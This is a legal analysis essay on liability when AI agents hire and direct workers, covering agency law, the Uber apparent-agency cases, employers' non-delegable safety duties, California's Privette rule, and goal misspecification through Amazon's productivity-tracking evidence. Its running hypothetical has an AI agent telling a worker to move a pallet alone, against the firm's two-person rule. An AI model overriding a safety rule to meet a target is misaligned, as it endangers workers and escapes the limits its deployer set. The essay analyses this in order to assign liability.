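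Agency law deals with this problem when the agent is human. Suppose a man hires Ana for the day in his own name without mentioning that he is acting for the storage firm. The firm is then an undisclosed principal. If it authorised him to hire her, the contract generally binds both him and the firm, so Ana can sue him and, once she finds out about it, the firm. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, the firm cannot rely on private limits on his authority that a worker who knew about the firm would not have expected. If he says he is acting for someone but not whom, he is usually a party to the contract along with his principal.

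When the agent is software, the worker has no human intermediary to sue or question. The deployer still owes her the money, but she has to find the deployer first. She also loses a safeguard against broken promises. A human agent who claims authority he lacks is normally liable for the resulting loss, so the worker can sue him if the firm escapes liability. If an AI agent exceeds its authority and the deployer escapes liability, she may have nobody to sue.

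JURIST names three parties that could be on the other side of a RentAHuman contract: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The company that owns the account is usually the most natural choice, because it connected the agent to the site and wanted the work done. It may also be traceable, since the site's payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. English courts can order a business mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, and American claimants can often sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the platform's records. Either procedure would cost far more than most of these jobs pay.

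The platform holds the fee until the job is done, which protects the worker's agreed price. This does not cover an injury or a bonus that the agent promises by text halfway through the job.

A company may sometimes take the human intermediary's place. Frankfurt Kurnit discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed job applicants' discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, a vendor of screening software, was an agent of the employers that used it. Although that case was not about contracts, a vendor whose service hires workers in the vendor's own name for a customer it does not identify resembles the man who hired Ana, and a worker hired this way could argue that the vendor is a party to her contract.

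### When a contractor seems to work for the company

A similar idea applies to injuries, and lawyers usually call it apparent agency. If a company leads a customer to believe that an independent contractor works for it, the company may have to pay for the contractor's wrongs as if the belief were true. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the claimant must prove that the company caused the belief, that she relied on it to her detriment, and that her reliance was reasonable.

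On 5 February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix applied this rule to Uber. Jaylynn Dean, who was 19 at the time, said an Uber driver raped her during a ride in Tempe, Arizona, in November 2023. The driver maintained that she had consented. Dean sued the company but not the driver, according to *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable* (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026).

Uber's defense relied on its business model and its driver screening. Its head of US city operations, Chad Dobbs, testified that "a driver is not an Uber driver" but someone who chooses to use the service, according to Courthouse News' *Uber denies liability for drivers in sexual assault trial*. Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* reports that the driver had passed 12 background checks in seven years and completed about 10,000 rides.

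The jury rejected Dean's claims that Uber had been negligent and that the app's design was defective, and it awarded no punitive damages, the extra sums meant to punish a defendant. But it ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million because it found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent. In Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*, one juror said that the company's own social media described "taking an Uber with your Uber driver", which made Dean's belief easy to understand. The Daily Journal notes that the jury found apparent agency despite Uber's disclaimers about its drivers.

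The verdict may be overturned. In March, Uber asked the judge to set it aside, arguing that Arizona law does not allow liability for an ostensible employee's acts of this kind, according to Law360's *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al* (2026). Uber has also said it will appeal over the jury instructions, and the dispute appears unresolved as of early December. Michael Green, a tort scholar, says in Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026) that many jurisdictions do not hold a principal liable for an agent's act that was not in the principal's interest. He adds that the American Law Institute amended its Restatement of Torts in 2025 to allow employers to be held liable for sexual assaults by employees.

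Other cases against Uber have not settled the point. In 2025 a San Francisco jury found that the company was negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault. In April 2026 a North Carolina jury awarded another passenger $5,000, but *Uber’s Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* (Brown, 2026) explains that this case rested on a transport company's own duty to its passengers, not on apparent agency. By July there were nearly 4,000 federal suits, and Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* (2026) reports that the judge wanted new test cases because the results so far gave little guidance on negligence. The third federal test case, from Texas, might have helped, but Uber settled it in October just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

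In a private ruling in September, an arbitrator went further on ordinary accidents, awarding $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who was struck and killed after her Uber driver pulled over beside a California highway. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator rejected the argument that Uber is only a technology platform. Arbitration awards do not bind courts.

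Apparent agency could matter a great deal to companies whose AI agents send contractors to customers. Suppose the storage firm's agent finds Ana on a marketplace and writes to a customer that "our technician" will arrive at three to collect some boxes. The customer lets her in because of that message, and she carelessly drops a box on his foot. He never dealt with the marketplace and had no reason to think Ana was in business for herself. He believed she worked for the firm because of a message sent in its name, and a court that treated the message as the firm's own would easily trace that belief to the firm. This case is easier than Dean's because Ana was doing the job the firm had sent her to do.

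The agent could weaken the customer's claim by telling him clearly before the visit that Ana is an independent worker. The Dean verdict suggests that a disclaimer in the terms of service may not be enough if everything the customer sees has the company's name on it. A deployer would also have to check what its agent writes, since a single reassuring sentence to a customer can easily undo the disclaimer.

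This rule would help Ben less, because he probably did not rely on any belief about who employed Ana. Like respondeat superior, it requires a wrong by a human, so it would not help him if Ana was careful.

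## Which duties to workers stay with the company whatever it hands to an AI?

Ben may get nothing if every human involved was careful, because vicarious liability requires a person who did something wrong. If Ana is an employee, she can argue instead that the storage firm broke a duty it owed her personally. Lawyers call such a duty non-delegable, but the firm may still hand the work of keeping her safe to a manager, a contractor or a program. It stays liable if they do that work badly.

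In a claim for breach of a non-delegable duty, the company is liable for its own wrong, not for someone else's tort. Ana therefore has to show that her employer owed her protection and did not provide it, but she doesn't have to show that the agent is a person or an employee.

### From a coal mine to a swimming pool

The employer's duty comes from *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938), a Scottish case that English courts follow. Mr English was in a coal mine at the end of the day shift when someone started the haulage plant, which crushed him before he could reach a manhole. It was common practice to stop the haulage during shift changes, according to isurv's *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English*, a case note for surveyors.

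The company had left a qualified manager to run the mine. It could not be vicariously liable for his mistakes, because at the time employers were not liable to one employee for another's carelessness. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the duty to provide a safe system of work was the company's own. Lord Macmillan accepted that an owner who lacks the technical knowledge to run a mine must appoint someone who has it. If that person fails, the owner is still responsible, however sensible the appointment. A storage firm that doesn't understand its own software is in much the same position.

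An Oxford University Press podcast for law students lists the parts of the duty as competent staff, adequate plant and materials, a proper system of work and a safe place of work. Ana's claim best fits the system of work, which covers how an employer organises a job, including how many people do it, in what order and on whose instructions.

An employer must take reasonable care both to devise a safe system of work and to operate it. The House of Lords held this in *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1986), where an employer sent a man to work on a tug that belonged to its parent company. He was supposed to knock on the wheelhouse once the ropes were safely aboard, but the captain moved off before the knock and the man lost a leg. The employer was liable even though the captain worked for the parent company. The storage firm devised a safe system when it wrote its two-person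 rule, but its agent was operating that system when it messaged Ana.

The duty also covers work given to outside specialists. In *Carr v Brands Transport*, the High Court considered the alleged faults of a transport manager who handled a company's regulatory compliance as an independent contractor. The title of Devereux Chambers' *Employer liable to its owner-director for independent contractor's negligence* indicates that the company was liable even though the injured employee also ran it. A vendor whose software handles a firm's safety checks resembles that manager quite closely.

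The fullest modern account of these duties is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council responsible for the school employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard, who came through an independent contractor. Lower courts struck out the claim that the council owed the girl a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court restored it and held that the council would be liable if the teacher or the lifeguard had been careless. Lord Sumption identified five features of such cases:

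- The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection.
- A relationship that existed before the accident places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
- The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself or through others.
- The defendant has delegated to a third party some function that is an integral part of the duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
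- The third party has been negligent in performing that function, not in some side matter.

An employee does not have to satisfy this list, since Lady Hale called the employer's responsibility for safety the prime example of a personal duty already established in law.

Lady Hale defended the decision by imagining three girls injured in similar swimming lessons. The first goes to a private school, which owes her a duty under its contract with her parents. The second goes to a school that employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. The third, Clara, goes to a school that uses a contractor. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would be perplexed if Clara alone could not sue. Similarly, if an employed foreman, an agency foreman and an AI agent each give a warehouse worker the same dangerous order, it would be strange if only the worker who obeyed the AI went without compensation.

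Lord Sumption added that schools used to perform most of these functions through their own staff, so the duty largely preserves the liability they had before outsourcing. A firm that replaces its foreman with software escapes vicarious liability just as a school does when it replaces its swimming teacher with a contractor.

The court also limited the exception to stop it from "eating up the rule" that people answer for their own fault. A school is not normally liable for a careless bus driver or zookeeper, because it has not handed them control over the child. Nor is it liable for a contractor's mistakes if its duty was only to arrange a service, not to provide it.

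### The taskforce's passage on AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation draft on AI liability covered only vicarious liability. The final version of July 2026 added a discussion of non-delegable duties. *FutureProof* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes this as one of the most important changes from the draft.

The taskforce's main example is a hospital trust in the National Health Service that buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer. According to Mandagere, this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for providing. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), written for the health sector, cites paragraph 36 for this passage and concludes that the trust remains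 responsible for using AI competently.

The taskforce also names the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, so the passage covers Ana if she is on the payroll. Mishcon de Reya says the taskforce concluded that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for the harm even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. According to A&O Shearman, a trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

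Applying *Woodland* to an AI agent appears to extend the rule, because the last of Lord Sumption's five features is a negligent third party and software cannot be negligent. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) also describes the rule as requiring a negligent third party. If the vendor built the agent carelessly, the vendor can be the third party and the rule applies as it stands. The rule is harder to apply if the vendor was careful too.

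On a narrow reading, Ana then loses, because some person still has to be at fault. Lady Hale described the duty as seeing that whoever performs it does so "without fault". An older case, *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), also supports this reading. A piece of metal flew off a badly hardened tool into a worker's eye, and the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have found the defect. In 1969 Parliament made employers liable for defective equipment, but only where the defect is someone's fault. It is uncertain whether software that gives orders counts as equipment.

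On a broader reading, which Lord Macmillan gave in 1938, the court asks whether the employer's duty was performed, not whether the delegate was to blame. In a 1995 case discussed in *Woodland*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital can breach its duty to a patient through the acts of a staff member who owed the patient no duty. An AI agent also owes no one a duty, but the comparison is not exact because Lord Browne-Wilkinson was talking about negligent acts by a human being.

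The broader reading seems better for an agent that directs people. The tool in *Davie* was something a worker used, whereas the storage firm's agent decides how many people move a pallet, which the law makes part of the employer's job. The taskforce appears to have taken this view, but no English court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

The firm could also rely on an exception in *Wilsons*. Lord Wright said that an employer does not break its personal duty through a foreman's casual negligence or a "casual departure from the system of working". The firm could argue that it had a safe system and that one bad message was a casual departure from it. The exception rarely matters today when a human foreman is negligent, because the employer is vicariously liable for him. The firm is not vicariously liable for an AI agent, so the exception could leave Ana without compensation.

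Courts should probably reject the argument that the agent's message was a one-off lapse within a safe system. The tug captain in *McDermid* also departed from a safe practice on one occasion, and the employer still lost. Here, the agent's instructions made up most of the system itself on that shift.

### Reasonable care or a safe result?

A non-delegable duty stays with the employer even if it hands the task to someone else, but this does not raise the standard of care. An English employer must take reasonable care and does not have to guarantee that nobody will get hurt.

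In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), rain flooded a factory and left the floor slippery with oil. The managers spread sawdust as far as it would go and kept the works open, and a man on the night shift slipped. He lost his case in the House of Lords. Lord Porter treated the seriousness of closing the works and sending the shift home as one of the factors to weigh.

*Dean Ward & Anor v BCA Automotive Ltd* (2026) repeats the usual standard, that of a reasonable and prudent employer. Such an employer weighs the likelihood and severity of an injury against the effectiveness, cost and inconvenience of the precautions. It also has to keep reasonably up to date as knowledge of a danger develops, and may have to do more than other employers if it knows more than they do. A firm that uses AI agents would presumably have to follow reports of how they fail. A firm that has already seen its agent drop a rule under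 time pressure would have to do more than one that has not.

Judges can apply this standard to an AI agent's order without examining the model, by asking whether a prudent employer who knew what the firm knew would have given Ana that instruction. A tipping pallet can crush someone, and waiting for a second person would have delayed one shipment. No prudent employer would have sent the message, and the cause does not matter, whether it was a vague prompt, a lost note or something nobody can reconstruct. This is the foreman standard that would have helped Ben, but it follows more naturally for an employee, because the order is part of a system that the employer itself must run with care.

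If the agent had sent two people and given them enough time, and the pallet had tipped because goods shifted inside a sealed box, the firm would owe Ana nothing for the accident, since nobody would have run the system carelessly.

A Hong Kong case, decided under rules that come from English law, is the nearest example of a court judging work assigned through an app. Mondaq's *Safety by design* describes a motorcycle delivery rider working an evening shift as a typhoon approached. His employer sent weather updates through a messaging platform while its delivery app kept allocating orders. The authorities raised the No. 8 typhoon signal at about 10:40 pm, and the rider finished his last order at 10:58. By his account, the wind blew him off his motorcycle on his way home. The court held that the system was unsafe and found the employer 80% responsible and the rider 20%. It treated the warnings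 and the orders as parts of one system, which also seems the right way to treat a firm that keeps its safety rule in one file while its AI agent works from another.

English safety statutes also impose duties, mostly enforced by criminal prosecution. In *Regina v British Steel Plc* (1994), a falling platform killed one of two subcontractors who were moving a steel tower under the company's supervision. The Court of Appeal held that the company could not avoid criminal liability by delegating its responsibilities to a competent person. Its only defence would have been to show that it did what was reasonably practicable. The regulations on manual handling require employers to avoid or reduce risky lifting as far as is reasonably practicable. However, Devereux Chambers explains that since 2013, an employee who wants compensation for a breach of such regulations has had to show that the employer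 also breached its ordinary duty of care. So the regulations help Ana mainly as evidence of what a careful employer does.

### Why American employees seldom use the duty

American law has the same principle. Under section 7.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal required by law or contract to protect someone cannot avoid liability by delegating the task, "whether or not the delegate is an agent". Those last words matter here because software is not an agent under the Restatement's definitions. The section applies only to a company that already has a duty to protect by law or contract.

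The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to follow detailed safety standards. A company that lets software assign the work is still the employer, so it keeps these duties. The storage firm's two-person rule would count against the firm, because the rule is good evidence that the firm had recognised the hazard.

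Employers often defend themselves by blaming a worker who broke the rules. For this defense to work, they have to show that they had a rule, told staff about it, checked for violations and enforced it. That would be difficult for a firm whose agent told the worker to ignore the rule. But the government enforces the Act through inspections and fines, and an injured worker cannot sue for damages under it. The Act also does not cover people who are genuinely self-employed.

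An injured employee normally claims workers' compensation and generally cannot sue her employer for negligence. Ana would only have to show that the injury arose from her work, which avoids nearly all the difficult questions about AI and fault. Her own carelessness would not normally matter either. She would get medical treatment, part of her lost wages (in California, typically about two thirds up to a weekly cap) and a payment for any permanent disability, but nothing for pain and suffering.

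American courts seldom consider a firm's non-delegable duty to its employees, because workers' compensation usually replaces negligence suits. Texas is the main exception because it lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation. An injured employee of a company that has opted out can sue for negligence, and Texas courts treat the employer's basic safety duties as non-delegable. An injury case from a Texas warehouse run by an AI agent could easily lead to the first American ruling on whether those duties stay with a company that hands them to an AI.

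Workers' compensation still treats a human boss and an AI agent differently in one respect. When the employer is a corporation, California increases the award by half if serious and wilful misconduct by an executive, managing officer or general superintendent caused the injury. If a general superintendent had knowingly ordered Ana to break the rule, she might get the increase. An agent that runs the whole warehouse may do a superintendent's job, but the statute was written with people in mind, so she would have to show that someone senior knew what the agent was doing.

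### Contractors and the *Privette* rule

Workers' compensation does not cover genuine contractors unless they or the firms that employ them have bought coverage. They can sue the company that hired them, but in California they usually lose, because someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for injuries to the contractor's workers. The state's highest court held this in *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), in which hot tar burned a roofing contractor's employee and he sued the owner of the building.

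California courts presume that anyone who hires a contractor hands over responsibility for safety along with the job. The California Court of Appeal (2026) said in April that this rule applies to "any person or entity in the hiring chain". The rule also covers contractors who work alone. Even safety duties that regulations place on the hirer pass to the contractor, according to the account of an earlier airline case in Midpage's *Gonzalez v. Mathis*. British Steel could not hand over its duties to a subcontractor under English criminal law, but a California hirer can more or less do so in a civil claim.

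The California Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021) gives some of the reasons why hirers are generally not liable for on-the-job injuries to independent contractors or their workers. Contractors can include the cost of precautions and insurance in their price, they can get workers' compensation cover, and hirers usually choose them for their expertise. Gibson Dunn (2021), a law firm, adds that hirers typically don't control the work.

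These reasons hardly fit someone an AI agent has found for the afternoon. Ana agreed a fee in a few messages, and nothing suggests that it allowed for insurance. The firm did not choose her because she knew more about pallets than it did, and its agent told her what to do. But courts have applied the rule where some of its reasons were missing. The owner's housekeeper told Gonzalez, a contractor who cleaned a skylight, to go up on the roof and tell his employees to use less water. He slipped and fell, and Proskauer's *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021) notes that he had no workers' compensation insurance at the time. He lost in the state's highest court, which declined to make a landowner liable for a danger the contractor already knew about.

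The California Supreme Court's *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021) recognises two exceptions. A hirer can be liable if it withholds critical information about a concealed hazard, or if it keeps control over the contractor's work and its use of that control affirmatively contributes to the injury. The first exception could help Ana if the pallet was much heavier than it looked and nobody told her. A pallet that is plainly heavy is not a concealed hazard, even if she has never heard of the two-person rule.

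### Are step-by-step orders retained control?

In *Miller v. Roseville Lodge No. 1293* (2022), the California Court of Appeal divided the retained-control exception into three parts. The hirer must keep control over how the contractor works. It must actually use that control by getting involved in the job, so that the contractor is not fully free to choose its own methods. And this involvement must affirmatively contribute to the injury.

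An agent that directs every step seems to meet this description. Ana's agent chose the pallet and the moment, told her to work without help and offered her extra money if she did. In the summary *Gonzalez v. Mathis*, Wright, a lawyer, advises hirers that they can tell a contractor what to do but should avoid saying how to do it. Telling Ana to work alone was an instruction about how. Wright also warns against refusing to let a contractor take safety precautions, and an order to go ahead without a second person comes close to that.

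In *Degala v. John Stewart Company* (2023), the California Court of Appeal found enough evidence of retained control for the case to go forward, and reversed a ruling that had ended it early. Degala had not yet won, but contractors often lose before their case reaches a jury.

The firm would reply that "move the next pallet" is an instruction about what to do and when. Hirers routinely set deadlines and priorities without controlling a contractor's methods. On this view, the agent mentioned working alone because nobody else was free, and Ana could still have split the load, fetched equipment, waited or refused.

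The firm's best precedent is a case described in Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Report*. A worker named McCullar told SMC, the company whose control over the work was in dispute, that there was ice on the floor. SMC, which had allegedly caused the ice, told him to go back to work. He was hurt, and the appeal court held that *Privette* barred his claim. A firm can argue that if ordering a worker back to an icy floor did not make SMC liable, ordering a worker to move a pallet does not make the firm liable either.

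The cases differ because the message to Ana specified the method that created the danger, rather than only sending her back to a dangerous place. *An update on the Privette Doctrine* (Ruby and Arrincon-Tepeli, 2022) advises injury lawyers to focus on the court's analysis in *Sandoval* and *Gonzalez*, not just on who won. Under that analysis, an agent's running orders are good evidence of control if they tell the worker how to do the job. Many messages about what to do next are weaker evidence, although a contractor who gets them often enough, such as every few minutes, is no longer free in any useful sense.

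The firm could also argue that nobody there exercised any control, because the agent wrote the order by itself. California's AB 316 should largely close off this argument, because it rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Ana would still have to prove that the firm exercised its control negligently, which again raises the question of whether to judge the message or the people who set up the agent.

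Evidence of detailed control also tends to show that Ana was never a contractor. The firm's messages may therefore defeat both the *Privette* rule and the contractor label, which would move her claim back into workers' compensation.

### Ana's injury claim

If Ana is an employee in England, she should win her claim against the firm. The firm had to run a safe system of work, and its agent told her to do a two-person job alone. She doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the manager's prompt or the vendor's design. English law allows employees to sue, and employers must carry insurance for such claims. The court may reduce her damages if she knew the job required two people. Her claim is uncertain only if the firm and the vendor were both careful, and even then the taskforce's reasoning supports her.

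If the agent hired her that morning, she would first argue that she was an employee for safety purposes. In *Lane v Shire Roofing* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted this argument from a self-employed roofer who had taken on a single job for a fixed fee. Working for a day on the firm's premises and supplying only her labour looks at least as much like employment. If the argument fails, the *Woodland* features probably won't help her, since an adult who can turn down a job is not much like the schoolchild in that case. She would then need to prove ordinary negligence, which she could do on these facts with the same evidence as Ben.

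In California, if Ana is on the payroll, she claims workers' compensation and can't sue the firm. If the agent hired her that morning, the result is probably the same, because the ABC test almost certainly makes her an employee and has also governed workers' compensation since July 2020. A firm that treats everyone as a contractor may have no workers' compensation insurance. An employee can then sue it for damages, and the law presumes that it was negligent.

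If a court nevertheless found that she was a contractor, her claim would depend on whether the company had retained control over how she did the work. The agent told her to move the pallet alone, so she should at least get her case to a jury. If the agent had told her only that the next pallet had to leave by six, she would probably lose.

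## What happens to workers when software pursues the wrong target?

The manager in Ana's case told the agent that every pallet had to leave by six and did not mention lifting. This is goal misspecification, which means giving a system a target that leaves out something its designer or the people affected care about. Employers set targets like this long before AI agents existed, and for about a decade software has enforced them on warehouse workers and delivery riders. Their experience is probably the best guide to what an agent with a similar target may do, and it affects which injuries a company can later call unforeseeable.

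### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse earns $0.10 on each item a worker picks, before the cost of injuries. At r items an hour, its hourly profit is $0.10 × r. Suppose injuries cost an average of $0.0002 × r² an hour, including treatment, lost wages and pain. If the rate doubles, the profit doubles but the cost of injuries quadruples. No worker can sustain more than 400 items an hour.

| Items per hour | Profit before injuries | Cost of injuries | Profit after injuries |
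|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $20.00 | $8.00 | $12.00 |
| 250 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 300 | $30.00 | $18.00 | $12.00 |
| 400 | $40.00 | $32.00 | $8.00 |

Software that maximizes profit before injury costs sets the rate at 400 items an hour, because a higher rate always increases that profit. If it also subtracted injury costs, it would stop at 250, where one more item adds as much injury cost as profit. At a rate of r items an hour, each extra item adds about $0.0004 × r in injury cost, which is 10 cents at 250. At 400, the last item earns 10 cents and adds about 16 cents in injury cost. The managers see $40 an hour instead of $25 and think the software has improved the business, but profit after injury costs has fallen from $12.50 an hour to $8.

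These numbers are invented. The software sets too high a rate whenever workers can reach a speed at which the harm from an extra item exceeds the profit on it.

So far the example assumes that the firm bears every cost, but workers bear some of it, since workers' compensation pays only part of lost wages and nothing for pain. If the firm pays half the cost of injuries, the best rate for the firm is 500 items an hour, which is more than anyone can manage, so it also chooses 400. The firm gains from slowing down only if it pays more than five eighths of the cost. Stricter liability would raise its share, but software that doesn't count injuries will set the rate at 400 however much the firm pays.

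Holmström and Milgrom explained in 1991 why people respond to such targets in much the same way. In their paper on jobs with several tasks, a worker divides effort between things the employer can measure and things it can't. If the employer rewards only what it measures, the worker shifts effort there from everything else. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to spend time on students' curiosity or character. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that employers should sometimes weaken the reward for the measured task, or even pay a fixed wage, because a stronger reward would do too much harm to the other tasks. Warehouse scanners count items but do not record whether workers lifted them safely. If Holmström and Milgrom are right, posters about safe lifting will do little as long as workers can lose their jobs for being slow.

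### Rates and time off task at Amazon

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon, is the most detailed public account of such a system. The committee's majority staff, under its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from the company. The workers had come forward on their own, so they are not a representative sample of more than 740,000 American warehouse employees. The internal documents are stronger evidence, although Amazon disputes the staff's interpretation of them.

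Amazon uses scanners and computers to measure workers in several ways. The "rate" is the number of tasks completed in an hour. Workers in warehouses with robots described expected rates of up to 450 items an hour for picking, and 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, on a machine that seals envelopes. "Takt time" is the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent on trips to the toilet, machine faults and conversations with colleagues.

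Amazon's "time off task" measure formerly counted any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans. By 2024, Amazon counted "unknown idle time" after a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, and this became time off task once it passed an hour. According to Engadget's *Senate probe*, Amazon changed the policy soon after a 2021 newspaper report on its injury rates.

Amazon denies that it sets quotas. It told Senate staff that it bases expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, and asks people only for what the vast majority already do. But its software ranked people in roles such as picking and sent automatic warnings to the slowest 5 percent. Someone is always in the slowest 5 percent, however fast everybody works, so a ranking like this can push people to speed up without any manager raising the target. In October 2020, a worker also had to be below half the expected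 rate to get an automatic warning. The staff did not know whether that condition still applied.

Workers told the staff that, to keep up, they skipped safety steps such as using ladders properly and asking a colleague for help with heavy lifting. Ana's agent told her outright to lift without help, whereas these workers had a safety rule and a speed target and said they could not meet both. The company could always cite the rule, because its software never told anyone to break it.

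### Did the pace cause the injuries?

In 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 4.8 for all American warehouses, including Amazon's. The Senate HELP Committee staff calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon argues that it should be compared with warehouses that have more than 1,000 workers, whose rate was 5.4, because its own buildings in that category average 1,400 employees. But Amazon employs nearly 80 percent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the comparison is mostly with its own warehouses. In courier and express delivery, which Amazon counts separately, its rate of 6.3 was well below the industry's 9.7.

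None of these comparisons can show what caused the injuries, because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in their robots, goods, shift lengths, staff experience and completeness of injury records.

Amazon's main argument against the staff's conclusion is that its recorded injury rate fell 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. The staff reply that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 percent above 2017's. On those figures, the 2023 rate was still about a tenth lower than 2017's. The bigger problem with Amazon's argument is that deliveries can get faster without anyone working faster. Amazon says it sped up deliveries by storing goods closer to customers. If so, the trend shows little about what happens to a picker whose rate goes up from 250 to 350.

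In 2020 Project Soteria, a team of Amazon's own researchers, analysed about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible influences on injuries. Early in the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, and injuries fell sharply. The team concluded that both changes had helped. It estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed.

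Those findings fit Holmström and Milgrom's theory well, because people got hurt less after Amazon weakened the reward for speed. But the pandemic also changed orders, staffing, absences and perhaps people's willingness to report an injury. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that the team had not properly controlled for such factors. The doubling of risk after a warning is also hard to interpret. Fear may make people rush, as the team suggested, but a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury.

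In 2022 Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the work. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and that people averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of people averaging 100. It suggested that some workers were more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty."

This comparison has the opposite problem of making speed look safe. Suppose a strong picker handles 250 items an hour and gets hurt once in 1,000 shifts, while a picker with a sore shoulder handles 100 and gets hurt twice in as many shifts. The faster picker is hurt less often, but raising the target could still make both more likely to be hurt. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow the same worker over time, that it had data on how fast people worked but not on the rates expected of them, and that a high target could make people rush.

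An experiment would have given stronger evidence than either analysis. Soteria proposed a trial that would have slowed the work directly by adding 10 to 15 seconds between the robots that bring shelves to each worker, but Amazon stopped it on Core AI's recommendation. In an earlier trial at one warehouse, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, and their muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, then rose above 300. The trial covered only one site for about three months, but it suggests that injuries can sometimes be reduced with little loss of output.

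Research outside Amazon also supports a link between speed and injuries. Bender, Green and Heywood (2012) found that European workers paid by the piece were about five percentage points more likely than others to report a work injury. Dangerous jobs might use piece rates more often, so Artz and Heywood (2015) followed the same Americans over time. Blue-collar workers were more likely to be hurt in periods when their pay depended on output, a pattern that is harder to explain by the kind of person who takes such work.

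Robots have mixed effects on worker injuries. Gihleb and colleagues reported in 2022 that injury rates fell more in American areas where industry adopted more robots, presumably because machines took over some of the dangerous jobs. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that those with robots had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. Robots spare people much of the walking and heavy lifting, but the remaining work is faster and more repetitive. This would explain how a company can truthfully report fewer serious accidents while many of its workers complain of back and wrist problems.

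This evidence makes it likely that pressure to work faster causes some injuries, but it doesn't show how many of Amazon's injuries result from that pressure.

### What Amazon knew

Amazon's managers seem to have been aware of the harm injuries caused. In August 2020 the Soteria team recorded that managers had rejected its first proposals and asked instead for ways to reduce injuries without slowing work or delaying deliveries. The team then looked for the highest work rate that would not increase injuries. For pickers in robot warehouses, it settled on 341 items an hour, up from 282, provided that Amazon also made several other changes, including full staffing and far more unpaid time off.

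That calculation counts injuries but treats the existing number as acceptable, so any improvement in safety makes room for a higher work rate. In the worked example, a firm already running at 300 items an hour would never return to 250 by this method.

Another Amazon project, Elderwand, estimated that a picker's back can tolerate 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and the project estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19 percent. It proposed that the software pause anyone who was going too fast. Amazon tried the pauses on a small scale, did not adopt them, and says that they were ineffective. According to testimony that Amazon's lawyers cited, the tool failed for technical reasons and could not enforce the limit. If so, the trial did not show whether the limit would work. The project had also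 warned that the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries.

Amazon replies that it never used Soteria because the study was unsound, and that Elderwand was an ordinary review of its safety processes. A company shouldn't have to adopt every proposal its analysts write. But according to the Senate HELP Committee, the doubts about Soteria's method appeared about two years after managers rejected its first proposals, and the 2020 document gives productivity as the reason for the rejection. "Wrong target" may therefore be too kind a description in some cases, because software can pursue exactly the target that managers chose after seeing the harm to workers.

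### What regulators achieved

On 19 December 2024, days after the Senate report, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement with Amazon that ended ten federal cases over ergonomic hazards. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000, over 90 percent of the penalties inspectors had proposed. It must also assess strain risks at its sites every year, train staff, give workers an anonymous way to raise concerns, and investigate feasible improvements. The two-year agreement is due to expire this month.

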